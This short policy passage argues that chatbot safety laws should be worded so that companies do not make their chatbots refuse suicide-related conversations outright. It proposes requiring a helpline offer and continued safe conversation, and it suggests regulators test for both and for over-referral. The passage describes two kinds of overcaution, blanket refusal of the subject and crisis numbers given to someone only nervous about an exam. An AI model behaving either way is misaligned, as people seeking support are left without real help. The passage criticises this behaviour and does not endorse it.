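Lawmakers can avoid much of the danger by wording the duty carefully. If companies must prevent "suicide content", they may make their chatbots refuse the subject, because a chatbot that refuses can't say the wrong thing. The law could instead require chatbots to offer a suitable helpline and keep talking safely. Regulators could test whether chatbots do both, and also check how often they give a crisis number to someone who is only nervous about an exam.
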